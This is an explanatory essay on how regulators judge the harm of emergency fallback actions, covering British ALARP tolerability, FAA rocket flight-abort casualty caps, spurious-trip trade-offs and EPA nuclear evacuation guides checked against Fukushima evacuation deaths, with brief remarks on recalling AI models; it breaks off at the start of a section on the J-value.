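# Accepting the harm of emergency fallback actions, and whether the criteria fit AI systems

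## What a fallback action is and how its harm is measured

A fallback action is a step that people or automatic systems take when normal operation is no longer trustworthy, in order to reach a less dangerous state. Engineers often call that end point the "safe state". It is seldom free of harm:

- Safety officers destroy a rocket that has strayed from its course, and the debris has to land somewhere.
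- Reactor operators vent a containment, the sealed building around a reactor, before the pressure bursts it, and the gas carries radioactive material to people downwind.
- A grid operator cuts off some districts to keep the rest of the network running, and patients there lose power for their medical equipment at home.
- An automated car that cannot go on stops in a traffic lane, where another car may hit it.
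- A developer withdraws an AI model that behaves dangerously, and everyone who relied on the model loses it at once.

A fallback often hurts different people from those the fault would have hurt. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of industrial risk, wrote in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) that when society regulates a risk, some people bear more of it and others less. For example, a dam endangers people who live near it and serves people further away. HSE concluded that experts alone should not make such choices, which call for public discussion and representative institutions. Neither is available during an emergency, so regulators and operators write acceptance criteria, which are rules, fixed in advance, for when the analysed harm of an action is tolerable.

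### Tolerable risk

HSE uses "tolerable" in a weaker sense than "acceptable". People tolerate a risk when they live with it to gain some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and keep trying to reduce it. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it as it is. The engineers' term "acceptance criterion" obscures this difference, because many such criteria define only what is tolerable.

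Under HSE's three tests for industrial risks, regulators refuse a risk that is too great, ask for no further precaution if it is already very small, and require anything in between to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unsolved questions about the most capable AI systems, gives the boundaries for British nuclear plants. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. For scale, HSE put the average person's yearly risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home at about 1 in a million.

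The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from the 1949 judgment in Edwards v. National Coal Board. A mine owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out the precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from the regulator HSE, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly proportionate. The law can therefore require a measure even when its costs exceed its benefits.

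How far the cost of a safety measure can exceed its benefit is a matter of judgment. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations, gave rough figures. For risks close to broadly acceptable, the cost had to be at least one or two times the benefit to count as grossly disproportionate. For risks bordering on unacceptable, it had to be at least ten times the benefit. The guidance valued a prevented death at about £1 million. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework.

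The guidance on hazardous installations also covered safety measures that move risk from one group to another, as many fallback actions do. Inspectors had to weigh the added risk against the measure's benefits, but only to the extent that the operator controlled that risk. HSE's example was a site that replaces a bulk tank of a hazardous substance with drums, which lowers the risk to neighbours but raises it for the workers who change the drums.

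Under the ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) principle, an operator whose fallback action already meets the harm threshold must still look for practical ways to make it less harmful, such as choosing a safer place for the car to stop.

### Trigger, acceptance threshold and firm limit

People often confuse three numbers when discussing fallback actions. The trigger is the measured condition at which the fallback must start, such as a pressure reading or a rocket's predicted impact point crossing a line on a map. The acceptance threshold is the number analysts compare the action's harm against when they apply an acceptance criterion. A firm limit is a value that nobody may exceed, however bad the alternative is.

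The trigger and the acceptance threshold have different units and apply at different times. During an emergency, the system compares sensor readings in pascals or metres with the trigger. The threshold applies to casualties or radiation doses, which analysts calculate months earlier and nobody recalculates while the rocket is in the air. At the design stage, analysts set the trigger so that the resulting harm stays below the threshold. They also have to allow for delay, because a system needs time to act after a reading crosses the trigger, and a trigger at the very edge of danger would start the action too late.

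Mistaking an acceptance threshold for a firm limit can do harm. Suppose a plant's designers had to show that a planned release of gas would cause no more than 0.05 casualties on average. When the release is needed, bad wind raises the expected casualties to 0.06, but holding the gas in would cause 3. A firm limit would require the crew to hold it in, but an acceptance threshold applies to the design and doesn't determine what the crew should do.

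Firm limits are easiest to keep when there is a harmless alternative. Under the US federal launch rules in eCFR's *Safety criteria*, an operator may start a flight only if the collective risk to the general public is no more than 0.0001 expected casualties. If the analysis shows a higher risk, the rocket stays on the ground and hurts nobody. After liftoff, the operator no longer has that option, and every remaining option may carry some risk.

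Some published numbers, such as the dose of 25 rem in US reactor licensing, are reference values. Designers and regulators use them to judge a design or a plan, without declaring harm up to that value acceptable. A reader who sees such a number without its explanation can easily mistake it for permission to expose people up to that level, or for a limit the crew must stay under during an accident.

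### Expected casualties

The most common unit of harm to people in launch safety is the expected casualty. eCFR's *Organization and Definitions* defines a casualty as a serious injury or a death. Expected casualties are the average number of casualties per operation if the same operation took place many times. A figure of 0.0001 means an average of one casualty per ten thousand launches. The same average could result if one launch in ten thousand causes one casualty, or if one in a million causes a hundred.

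That figure includes the probability that anything goes wrong at all. Conditional expected casualties leave it out: they are the average on the assumption that the failure, or the fallback, has already happened. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US launches, sets out the relation in *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024):

E[C | event] = EC(event) / P(event)

Here EC(event) is the event's contribution to expected casualties, P(event) is its probability, and the left-hand side is the conditional figure. For example, a hypothetical failure that happens once in a hundred flights and contributes 0.0001 expected casualties has a conditional figure of 0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.01. If engineers make the failure half as frequent, its contribution to expected casualties halves, but the conditional figure stays the same. The FAA uses the conditional measure to keep the result independent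 of how reliable the vehicle is. The measure also suits a crew deciding how to respond to a fault, because once the fault has happened, how rare it was doesn't help them decide.

The combined conditional figure for several events is an average weighted by each event's probability, so careless grouping can hide the worst event. Suppose that nine failures in ten would cause 0.001 casualties each and the tenth would cause 0.1. The combined figure is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.011, roughly a ninth of the harm in the bad case. The FAA asks operators for a separate calculation for each reasonably foreseeable type of failure. It defines a failure as reasonably foreseeable if a methodical assessment of the entire system can identify it, however improbable it is, and does not count brainstorming as methodical.

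Safety engineers also distinguish inherent risk, the level before any protective measure, from residual risk, the level that remains afterwards. A fallback action lowers residual risk by removing some of the fault's harm, but raises it by adding harm of its own. One example is recalling a deployed AI model, which Ziosi and colleagues list among the responses to a model whose risk is still unacceptable after mitigation. A full account of the residual risk would include how the recall affects the model's users.

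### Three questions about the same action

An acceptance criterion for a fallback action must specify what to compare the action's harm with. A cap sets a fixed limit on the harm of one use, as the US rule on launch aborts does for conditional expected casualties. A comparison with not acting weighs the harm of one use against the harm of continuing with the fault. A policy test compares the total harm of every use over the system's life with the harm that would have occurred without the fallback.

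Capping an action's harm and comparing the action with doing nothing can give different results. An action can meet a cap and still be worse than doing nothing, or be far better than doing nothing and still hurt more people than any cap would allow. Both tests also rely on the assumption that the fault is real, which is often false.

A spurious activation is a fallback action taken when nothing dangerous was happening. Engineers commonly build protective systems to be fail-safe, so that a broken sensor or a lost signal sends the plant into its safe state. This good design practice makes spurious activations more likely. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* treats untimely interruptions as a side effect of this design and argues that designers should calculate how often they will occur. IEC 61511, the international standard for the process industries, requires designers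 to specify a maximum rate of spurious trips for each automatic safety function. Besides lost production, spurious activations can cause stress on the affected equipment and hazards while operators restore the system, according to Lundteigen and Rausand (2008) in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*. In launch safety, the FAA lists the accidental firing of a destruct system as a possible cause of an explosion on a rocket that was flying correctly.

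An invented example shows how much this can matter. If a machine has a real fault and keeps operating, the expected harm is 0.3 casualties. Each use of the fallback causes 0.02 expected casualties, whether or not the fault is real, which is below the regulator's cap of 0.05 per use. The trigger is sensitive and activates the fallback 50 times for every real fault, 49 of them spuriously.

| Test | Harm with the fallback | Compared with | Result |
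|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on one use | 0.02 | 0.05 | Pass |
| Not acting on a real fault | 0.02 | 0.3 | Pass |
| Policy over all uses, per real fault | 50 × 0.02 = 1.0 | 0.3 | Fail |

The machine would hurt fewer people if it had no fallback, even though every use stays within the cap and every justified use does one-fifteenth of the harm of continuing. In general, let h be the harm of continuing with a real fault, f the harm of one fallback, and n the number of spurious activations for each real one. The policy does less harm than having no fallback only if (n + 1) × f < h. With the numbers above, it breaks even at n = 14, when one activation in fifteen is real.

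The engineers could make the fallback gentler, but it would do less harm than having no fallback only if they brought its harm below 0.006 per use, less than a third of the present figure. They could also make the trigger less sensitive. Suppose a new setting cuts the spurious activations from 49 to 4 for each real fault, but makes the sensors miss one real fault in five. The harm per real fault is then 0.8 × 0.02 for the caught faults, 4 × 0.02 for the false alarms and 0.2 × 0.3 for the missed faults, which makes 0.156. That is about half the harm of having no fallback, even though the machine now sometimes keeps running with a dangerous fault. The two settings would get the same result under both the cap and the comparison with not acting, because the harm of a single use is the same in both.

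The policy test is also the hardest to carry out, because it requires estimates of f, h and n. A cap requires only f, and a comparison with not acting requires only f and h. Even a long operating record may not supply n, because after a shutdown nobody can see whether an accident would have followed. Analysts have to judge which activations were spurious from what they know about how the system fails.

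Each criterion therefore needs some model of what can go wrong, even if it is only a list of possible faults and a rough estimate of their harm. That model is weak for opaque systems, meaning systems whose inner workings nobody can describe well enough to predict their behaviour. The question about AI is whether any of the criteria are still useful when the model is weak.

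## Capping the harm of a fallback, as in rocket launch aborts

The simplest of the three tests caps the harm from one use of a fallback. Its most detailed example is Part 450 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. Since March 2026, the FAA (2026) has issued all its commercial launch and reentry licences under this rule. Section 450.101 sets the safety criteria for a flight, and section 450.108 covers flight abort, the controlled ending of a flight that has gone wrong.

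In an abort, a pilot may head for an emergency landing site, or an automatic system may destroy the rocket. The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), guidance for launch operators, assumes that an abort will produce some hazardous impacts, because no known system vaporises all the debris. A rule that allowed no hazardous debris would forbid every abort, so the FAA instead limits the number of people the debris is likely to hurt.

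### From the whole flight to a single failure

The limit of 0.0001 expected casualties for the whole flight covers falling debris, toxic releases and blast waves, each weighted by its probability. The text in eCFR adds a limit for individuals: no member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury or death per launch. People working at neighbouring launch operations have looser limits, 0.0002 expected casualties for the group and one in 100,000 for each person. (Some online copies of the rule drop the minus signs from the exponents and print 1 × 10⁻⁴ as "1 × 104".)

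A flight can meet these limits and still carry a small chance of disaster. Operators therefore also calculate conditional expected casualties. They first do this as if the rocket had no abort system, and the worst result determines what they must install.

| Conditional expected casualties without an abort system | What the operator must install |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.001 | No abort system for this purpose |
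| Between 0.001 and 0.01 | A fault-tolerant system, tested beyond the conditions expected in flight |
| Above 0.01 | A system with a design reliability of 0.999, shown with 95% confidence |

*FAA Proposed Consequence Protection Criteria for Flight Safety Systems and Flight Abort* (Wilde, 2019) described a draft rule that set a reliability of 0.975 for the middle group. The rule now in force sets design and testing requirements for that group instead. Launches from remote sites, and rocket stages that cross only thinly populated regions, have usually fallen into this group.

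Besides separating the types of failure, operators normally repeat the calculation for each second of flight, so that safe minutes over water don't offset a dangerous moment above a city. The FAA recommends simulating at least 300 failures of each type per interval, and wants 75% confidence that the true figure is below the threshold. The calculation covers only people in "uncontrolled areas", meaning land where neither the operator nor a partner controls who is present. A separate limit for aircraft caps the chance of being hit by dangerous debris at one in a million.

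### The cap on the abort itself

Before launch, an operator that relies on an abort system must set flight safety limits, which determine when the system will act. Many of these limits are lines on a map. The operator must set them so that conditional expected casualties in uncontrolled areas stay at or below 0.01. This cap covers harm from the abort and harm from a rocket that keeps flying after it has lost any chance of a useful mission. A mission is useful if it can still achieve at least one objective. The operator decides what counts as an objective, but the FAA does not accept collecting data about the failure.

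An operator cannot meet the cap just by aborting less often, because the cap also covers a stray rocket that flies on. If aborting and flying on would both exceed the cap of 0.01, the operator needs an earlier trigger, a different route or a rocket that scatters less dangerous debris. The system must abort as soon as valid data show that the rocket has crossed a limit.

Some failures are exempt, such as an engine explosion on the planned course, a loss of thrust, or a break-up too quick for the abort system to prevent. According to the FAA's workshop slides *Flight Abort Hazard Control Strategy* (2024), these failures are exempt because an operator could prevent their harm only by aborting a rocket that was still on a useful mission.

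Besides meeting the cap, operators must design the limits to avoid any abort that would pose more collective risk to the public in uncontrolled areas than continued flight would. The FAA calls this a common-sense requirement. For each simulated malfunction, it asks operators to compare the conditional expected casualties of aborting with those of letting the rocket continue. This can delay an abort, because a stray rocket above a populated area may have to fly on until its debris would fall somewhere less populated.

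As a stray rocket's danger zone drifts towards a town, the expected harm of an abort rises towards the cap of 0.01. In guidance that is not legally binding, the FAA also considers it best practice to set the abort limit where an abort would do the least harm, even if a later abort would still stay within the cap.

Leaving the planned path does not always justify an abort either. In January 2018 a European Ariane 5 rocket lifted off in the wrong direction, which the FAA attributes to faulty software input. A rocket in this situation may still be working normally, and the US rule allows it to continue if its new path would have met the limit of 0.0001 expected casualties for a planned mission. Destroying such a rocket just for being off course would create debris with no safety benefit.

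### A worked example

Suppose an abort breaks a rocket into 100 dangerous fragments. Each has a casualty area of 10 square metres, which is the area within which it would seriously injure or kill a person. Together they cover 1,000 square metres, or 0.001 square kilometres. If the people below are evenly spread and have no shelter, the expected harm is this area multiplied by the population density:

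- Over 5 people per square kilometre, it is 0.001 × 5 = 0.005, so the abort passes.
- Over 20 people per square kilometre, it is 0.001 × 20 = 0.02, so the abort fails.

The dividing line is 10 people per square kilometre.

Comparing an abort with continued flight can change whether the abort is acceptable. Suppose that, over the emptier region, the rocket would cause 0.002 expected casualties if it flew on and fell into the sea. An abort would cause 0.005, which is within the cap, but the operator could not plan one there because it would more than double the risk. Over the more populated region, suppose the rocket would fly on to a city and cause 0.5 expected casualties. An abort would cause one twenty-fifth of that harm but still exceed the cap, so the operator would have to redesign the flight so that an abort came earlier, over fewer people.

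Operators also have to account for the chance that the abort system fails. Suppose an abort causes 0.004 expected casualties when the system works, and a stray rocket causes 2 when it fails. With a reliability of 0.999, the combined figure is 0.999 × 0.004 + 0.001 × 2, or about 0.006, which passes. With a reliability of 0.99, it is about 0.024, which fails, although a successful abort is as harmful as before. At these numbers, making the system more reliable would reduce expected casualties more than making the debris smaller.

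Real calculations apply the same principle in more detail. Analysts estimate where each group of fragments is likely to land, how many people are in that area and how well buildings protect them. They also account for fires and explosions on the ground. They can do this because they know roughly how rockets break up, how objects fall and where people live.

### Lost data and late aborts

The trigger depends on tracking data, which may disappear during the flight. A broken sensor or a gap in communications can cut off the data while the rocket flies normally. The rocket may instead have broken up or be flying out of control, and nobody can tell in real time which has happened. Aborting a healthy rocket would add risk, even over the open ocean, where there are ships and aircraft.

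The FAA handles the loss of all tracking data with a countdown. The system starts a timer when the data vanish and aborts the flight if they don't return before the timer reaches zero. Analysts work out in advance how long the timer should run for a given last known state of the rocket. The abort must happen before the rocket could reach a flight safety limit, leave the range of useful missions or endanger an uncontrolled area. For a rocket that was flying normally, the timer should also outlast the usual gaps in data, which reduces spurious aborts. If the rocket was already above a populated area, the system should wait until a normally flying rocket would have passed it.

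Equipment usually accounts for less than a second of the delay between trigger and abort. A human safety officer's reaction time is the longest and least predictable part, and the FAA's workshop slides use five seconds as a typical value. If the predicted impact point moves at 2 kilometres per second, it travels 10 kilometres in those five seconds, so the abort has to be triggered while the point is still at least 10 kilometres from the protected area.

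Operators must also trigger the abort before the rocket's motion can disable the abort system. For example, a fast roll can stop the rocket from receiving a destruct command from the ground. The abort has to happen before the roll becomes that fast, even if the rocket has not yet crossed a boundary on the map.

### When the duty to abort ends

Shortly before a rocket reaches orbit, an abort may no longer help. The predicted impact point is moving so fast that it crosses a populated region in seconds, and destroying the upper stage would scatter debris over that region anyway. An accidental abort could also leave debris in orbit.

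An operator may therefore end the duty to abort once it has confirmed that the rocket is healthy and can complete a useful mission. It may do so only if aborting during the rest of the flight would not materially reduce the risk of a disaster, and if no step with a raised chance of failure, such as an engine ignition, remains. The FAA counts a reduction as material only if it is at least a factor of two, because uncertainty about the population and how the rocket would break up could easily be that large.

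According to the FAA's workshop slides, conditional expected casualties may exceed 0.01 during this last part of the flight. The agency accepts the higher figure because the fallback cannot lower it much. Operators must still keep the risk of the whole flight within 0.0001 expected casualties.

### Where 0.01 comes from

The 0.01 figure has several precedents. Wilde, an FAA engineer, traces one to the safety distances around stored explosives. US agencies keep public buildings far enough away that an accidental explosion would send no more than one dangerous fragment per 600 square feet. If a person occupies 6 square feet, the chance of a hit at that limit is 6/600, or 0.01.

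Another precedent is an old principle that launches should endanger people on the ground no more than ordinary aircraft overhead do. Wilde compared the harm to people on the ground in fatal US aviation accidents from 1984 to 2013. General aviation, which consists mostly of small private aircraft, averaged 0.01 deaths and 0.03 casualties on the ground per accident, while airlines averaged about 0.9 deaths.

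The FAA had also used 0.01 in earlier decisions. On the Orbcomm-2 mission, SpaceX wanted to return the first stage of a Falcon 9 to its launch site, but some debris from a failure could have landed outside the permitted area. Analysts found that the conditional figure stayed below 0.01 even in the worst weather, and the FAA waived the older requirement to contain the debris. Engineers deliberately put a weak spot in the heat shield of SpaceX's Dragon capsule so that the capsule would break up after a launch failure instead of hitting the ground intact with its fuel on board.

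These precedents make a threshold of 0.01 defensible but do not determine it. The explosives standard limits the chance of death for one exposed person, while the launch rule adds up serious injuries and deaths across everyone in the area. A cap based on casualties in general aviation would be three times as high, and one based on airline accidents would be higher still. Wilde concludes only that the threshold "appears reasonable" given the range of aviation figures and the uncertainty of launch calculations.

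### Why the measure is conditional

The FAA's stronger argument for a conditional measure is that nobody knows a new rocket design's true failure rate in advance, and this uncertainty is typically the largest in an estimate of public risk. Even the most reliable expendable rockets failed about once in a hundred flights, according to Wilde. New rockets from experienced manufacturers failed about 30% of the time on their first flights, and those from inexperienced developers failed about twice as often.

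The cap on the whole flight is only as reliable as that estimate. If an operator claims one failure in 10,000 flights, the limit of 0.0001 expected casualties allows a failure that causes one casualty on average. If the rocket actually fails in 30% of flights, the true risk is 0.3 casualties per flight, 3,000 times the limit. With the same wrong claim, a cap of 0.01 expected casualties per failure would hold the risk to 0.003 per flight. That is still 30 times the limit for the whole flight, but a hundredth of the risk without the conditional cap.

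Each cap therefore covers a weakness of the other. The limit on the whole flight is stricter for a rocket known to fail often. At a 30% failure rate, it allows an average of only about 0.0003 casualties per failure. The conditional cap is stricter for a rocket with a high claimed reliability, and a more optimistic claim by the operator does not loosen it.

### What real flights can show

The break-up of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 is the best-documented example of debris falling over land. It was an accident during reentry, with no abort, and it killed all seven people on board. Searchers recovered about 90,000 pieces of debris, but nobody on the ground was hurt. The accident board commissioned a study to find out whether the lack of injuries on the ground was luck. According to Wilde, the study's estimate of expected casualties, given the break-up, was 0.14 to 0.36, depending on how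 much debris reached the ground. The chance of at least one casualty was near one in five.

Columbia's break-up was thus at least 14 times as dangerous to people below as the cap allows for an abort, yet the most likely outcome was still no casualties. A flight without injuries is therefore weak evidence that an operator met the cap. At exactly 0.01, there would be an average of one casualty per hundred aborts. If the shuttle had come down one orbit later and scattered its debris over Houston, the chance of at least one casualty would have been between 0.89 and 0.98.

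The same caution applies to SpaceX's Starship. On its first full test flight, in April 2023, the rocket lost control and its automatic system fired the destruct charges, but the vehicle stayed in one piece for about 40 seconds before it broke up over the Gulf of Mexico. Nobody was hurt. That delay is eight times the reaction time in the FAA's example, and a trigger line drawn for a shorter delay could be far too close to a town. The flight also showed that analysing an abort system only as working or failed misses the case where it works late. Operators have to include such delays and their uncertainty in the analysis, but they can do this only for delays they have foreseen.

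In January and March 2025, two Starship upper stages broke up late in their ascent. Debris fell around the Turks and Caicos Islands and the Bahamas, and airliners had to divert or wait. There were no reports of injuries. Most of the disruption was to air travel, which the conditional cap does not cover, so a flight can meet the cap of 0.01 on land and still disrupt air traffic across a whole region.

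### Other ways to comply

Operators can avoid the calculation for an abort if they use the most reliable type of abort system to keep all dangerous debris out of uncontrolled areas. This traditional approach is impossible if the planned route crosses populated land while the abort system is still in use.

Operators may also propose a different measure of harm, such as a risk profile, a curve that gives the probability of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on. The area under the curve equals the expected casualties, and its shape shows whether they come from single injuries or from rare disasters. The FAA built a comparison curve from 12,644 fatal general aviation accidents between 1982 and 2019, of which 117 killed someone on the ground. An operator can demonstrate equivalent safety if its curve is at least ten times lower. A risk profile addresses the objection that an average can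 hide a catastrophe, but it takes much more work, and the FAA does not require it.

A third route is to show that the vehicle hardly ever fails. The benchmark for general aviation is about 8 fatal accidents per million flights. An operator would need 87,000 flights without a failure to demonstrate that rate with only 50% confidence. The FAA authorised 204 commercial space operations in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Walsh's *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing*. At that pace, the industry would need more than 400 years to fly that many. The FAA expects that only phases in which a certified aircraft carries the rocket will initially qualify.

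The reliability benchmark is also rather lenient on large accidents. It allows about 8 failures per million flights when a failure would kill 0.01 people on the ground, and 0.8 per million when it would kill one person. The harm per failure rises a hundredfold while the permitted failure rate falls only tenfold, so the expected deaths per flight are ten times higher. The FAA based these figures on what aviation has achieved, not on a principle about how much worse a large accident is.

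### Objections to the cap

The limits apply to each flight separately and don't cap the yearly total, so the total risk grows with the number of flights. Walsh reports an FAA forecast of up to 507 operations a year by 2036. If every one reached the limit of 0.0001 expected casualties, the total would be about 0.05 a year, or one expected casualty every 20 years. That is small for a whole country, but the same people near a busy launch site bear much of the risk each time. Wilde replies that the FAA will review its criteria as flights become more frequent.

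A more basic problem is that operators have to calculate the harm only of reasonably foreseeable failures, and even a methodical search can miss some. As a backstop, a safety officer may abort a flight that is "obviously erratic". The FAA considers this rule important for failures nobody foresaw, but does not let operators rely on it for failures they could have foreseen, because it leaves too much to judgment. The rule can stop an unforeseen failure, but operators can't use it to calculate the harm, so the cap gives no assurance for such cases.

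The cap also leaves out much of the harm a launch can do, because conditional expected casualties exclude the crew, damage to wildlife and the cost of closed airspace. Other laws and reviews cover some of these harms, but the US government is trying to narrow those laws and reviews. Inman, Stimers and Perry report in *Cleared for Launch* (2026) that, following an executive order of August 2025, the FAA proposed in July 2026 to waive requirements of 13 laws, most of them environmental, for commercial space licences. In *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026), lawyers at Morgan Lewis see this as part of a move away from assessing the full range of a launch's effects during licensing.

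The FAA says that its requirements for public health and safety would stay in place, and the numerical limits of Part 450 were unchanged in August 2026. FLYING reports that industry and lawmakers have complained about slow reviews, while others worry that the FAA may be too permissive on safety. In *Streamlined Launch and Reentry License Requirements* (2020), the FAA conceded that some provisions of Part 450 might increase public risk compared with the old rules, but judged the increase minimal and justified by a public benefit.

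## Comparing the fallback with not acting, as in nuclear evacuation

Some regulators compare the harm of a fallback action with the harm of not acting rather than set a cap, because a cap can forbid an action that would have saved lives. US guidance on evacuation after a nuclear accident uses this comparison and sets no limit on the number of evacuation deaths.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes protective action guides, which are projected radiation doses at which it recommends particular actions to avoid those doses. For evacuation, the guide is 1 to 5 rem over the first four days, and officials should normally act at 1 rem. The rem is a unit of dose that accounts for the biological effects of different kinds of radiation, and 1 rem equals 10 millisieverts.

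### How a guide differs from a dose limit

A guide sets the dose that triggers moving people, whereas a dose limit restricts how much radiation a person may receive. Unlike the FAA's cap on the harm of an abort, the guide refers to the dose people would receive if they were not moved.

EPA's *Manual of Protective Action Guides and Protective Actions for Nuclear Incidents* (1992) says its guides "should not be regarded as dose limits". The guides don't separate safe doses from unsafe ones or define an acceptable risk in normal times. Some people may receive more than 1 rem even if officials follow the guidance. Officials may also depart from it, for example by keeping people indoors during a blizzard.

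EPA derived the guides from four principles. Officials should prevent acute radiation sickness, keep the later risk of cancer and genetic damage adequately low for an emergency, and reduce risk further where the cost is acceptable. Regardless of those three principles, a protective action's own risk to health should not exceed the risk it avoids. EPA's *PAG Manual* (2017), which replaced the 1992 edition, has three principles, including one that officials should balance protection with other factors and ensure that actions do more good than harm.

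### The estimated risk of evacuating

EPA's 1992 analysis listed three ways in which an evacuation can hurt people. They may have a traffic accident, or meet severe weather or a second disaster on the way. People who cannot easily move may also suffer from anxiety, unusual activity and separation from medical care. EPA put a number only on the traffic accidents. An earlier EPA study of real evacuations had found about the same risk of death per mile as in everyday driving, 9 in 100 million. For an assumed round trip of 100 miles, the risk per person is:

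9 × 10⁻⁸ × 100 = 9 × 10⁻⁶, or 9 deaths per million people moved

To compare this with radiation, EPA assumed that each rem adds 3 in 10,000 to a person's chance of fatal cancer, and that the risk stays proportional at low doses. The dose as dangerous as the journey is then:

9 × 10⁻⁶ / 3 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.03 rem

On these assumptions, leaving is safer than staying for anyone who would avoid more than 0.03 rem by leaving.

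Many evacuees avoid much less than the dose at the centre of the plume. Officials can't be sure where the wind will carry the radioactive material, so they evacuate a wider area, commonly a circle of 2 miles' radius and a 90-degree wedge downwind. Some people in the wedge would have received no dose. EPA therefore calculated the average dose avoided by the additional people evacuated when the boundary moves out from the 1 rem line to the 0.5 rem line. It was 0.34 rem in turbulent air and 0.07 rem in the stable air typical of nights with light winds. Both figures exceed 0.03 rem, so EPA concluded that the evacuation would do more good than harm on average.

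In stable air, the benefit of evacuating more people exceeds the harm by only a small margin. EPA's cost figures for one modelled reactor accident imply that moving the evacuation boundary would add about 278,000 evacuees, who would together avoid 19,800 person-rem (the sum of their individual doses). This would prevent about 5.9 fatal cancers and cause about 2.5 traffic deaths. The benefit would disappear if the evacuation were 2.4 times as deadly as EPA assumed.

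The benefit of evacuation should also include only the dose that people could not have avoided by staying indoors. EPA assumed that sheltering avoids half the dose, but the real share depends on the building. A wooden house without a basement blocks about 10% of the external radiation from a plume, and a large office building blocks 80% or more. Outdoor air also leaks in, so in an ordinary house that exchanges its air once an hour, people inhale about 36% of the dose they would inhale outdoors during a one-hour plume and 83% during a six-hour one.

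### Why the guide is 1 rem

EPA worked out what each principle implied for the choice of a number:

| Principle | Dose implied by EPA's analysis |
|---|---|
| Prevent acute effects | Below 50 rem for adults and 10 rem for a fetus |
| Keep the later risk adequately low | No more than 0.5 rem |
| Reduce risk where the cost is acceptable | Between 0.5 and 5 rem |
| Do less harm than the radiation avoided | At least 0.03 rem |

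The cost range assumed $185 per person for a four-day evacuation and a value of $400,000 to $7 million for each death avoided. The 0.5 rem figure for later effects corresponds to a fatal cancer risk of about 2 in 10,000. For routine pollution from a single source, EPA accepted lifetime risks between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. It judged that an emergency might justify risks up to ten times higher and called the choice of 0.5 rem subjective. Sheltering would avoid half the projected dose anyway, so an evacuation that avoids 0.5 rem corresponds to a projected dose of 1 rem.

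Comparing evacuation with not acting gave EPA only a lower bound for its evacuation threshold, about one-seventeenth of the 0.5 rem it chose. By EPA's figures, a healthy person who could avoid 0.2 rem by evacuating would be safer leaving than staying. EPA would still not normally recommend evacuating that person, because of the cost and the risk it considers tolerable in an emergency. The guide therefore depends on more than the rule that an action should do more good than harm.

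The comparison matters most for people who are hard to move. EPA allowed officials to wait to evacuate them, or the general public in dangerous weather, until the projected dose reached 5 rem, and up to 10 rem when hard-to-move people faced dangerous weather. EPA had no data on how much more dangerous these evacuations were and "arbitrarily assumed" a factor of five. Doses this high violate the principle on later health effects, but EPA accepted them because moving a patient could be more likely to kill them than the radiation.

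### Deaths in the Fukushima evacuation

The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 tested these assumptions. An earthquake and tsunami cut the plant's power. Within about a day, while operators were still trying to vent the containments, the government widened the evacuation zone from 3 to 20 kilometres. The zone included hospitals and care homes with about 2,200 patients and residents.

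*Loss of life after evacuation* (Tanigawa et al., 2012) reported that more than 50 patients died while being evacuated or soon afterward. The causes included hypothermia, dehydration and worsening of existing illnesses. Patients had spent hours on buses, often without medical staff, and some arrived at shelters that could not care for them.

The harm continued after the journey. In *Mortality risk amongst nursing home residents evacuated after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (2013), Nomura and colleagues followed 328 residents of five care homes in Minamisoma, a city north of the plant. Death rates after the evacuation were about 2.7 times as high as before the disaster. The change varied between homes, from no detectable increase to a near tripling, which suggests that preparation and care made a large difference. The study couldn't fully separate the effects of the move from those of the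 earthquake and the shortages that followed.

Japan also keeps an official count of "disaster-related deaths", which local authorities recognise when the aftermath of a disaster contributed to someone's death. Fukushima Prefecture has recognised more than 2,300, mostly of older people, compared with about 1,600 deaths there from the earthquake and tsunami themselves. Recognition helps to decide which families receive condolence payments, and it depends on who applies and how local panels judge each case. The count also includes people whose homes the tsunami destroyed, so it does not measure how many people the nuclear evacuation killed.

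The EPA says, without citing a source, that over 1,000 people died during evacuations in Japan, mainly elderly hospital patients from areas without power. That is far more than Tanigawa and colleagues counted, but they included only patients who died during the move or soon afterwards. By all these counts, the risk for frail people still appears much higher than 9 in a million.

### Was the radiation worse than the evacuation?

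Murakami and colleagues made the comparison for three of the evacuated care homes in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?*, published in 2015. They estimated the life expectancy that 191 residents and 184 staff would lose in four scenarios. Converted to rem, the results were:

| Scenario | Total loss of life expectancy |
|---|---|
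| Rapid evacuation, as happened | 11,000 person-days |
| Slower, well-prepared evacuation | 27 person-days |
| Staying and receiving 2 rem | 1,100 person-days |
| Staying and receiving 10 rem | 5,800 person-days |

The rapid evacuation shortened lives by about ten times as much as a dose of 2 rem would have. If the loss from radiation is proportional to dose, it would take about 19 rem to match the loss from the evacuation. That is almost twice the highest dose at which EPA would let officials delay an evacuation, so EPA's factor of five would have been too small for these homes.

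The result depends on three homes and on how badly their evacuation went. It also includes the staff, who were younger and had more years to lose to a cancer that might appear decades later, so the break-even dose for the residents alone would be higher. The low figure for the slower evacuation assumes that the homes had enough staff, food and power to wait safely, but many places near the plant did not.

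### The J-value and long-term relocation

An evacuation is an urgent move to avoid a high short-term dose of radiation. Many people from the Fukushima area stayed away for years. EPA calls this relocation and has a separate guide for it of 2 rem in the first year. Philip Thomas, Ian Waddington and colleagues assessed such long moves with the J-value, which tests whether a safety measure is worth its cost.

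The J-value starts from an index of quality of life:

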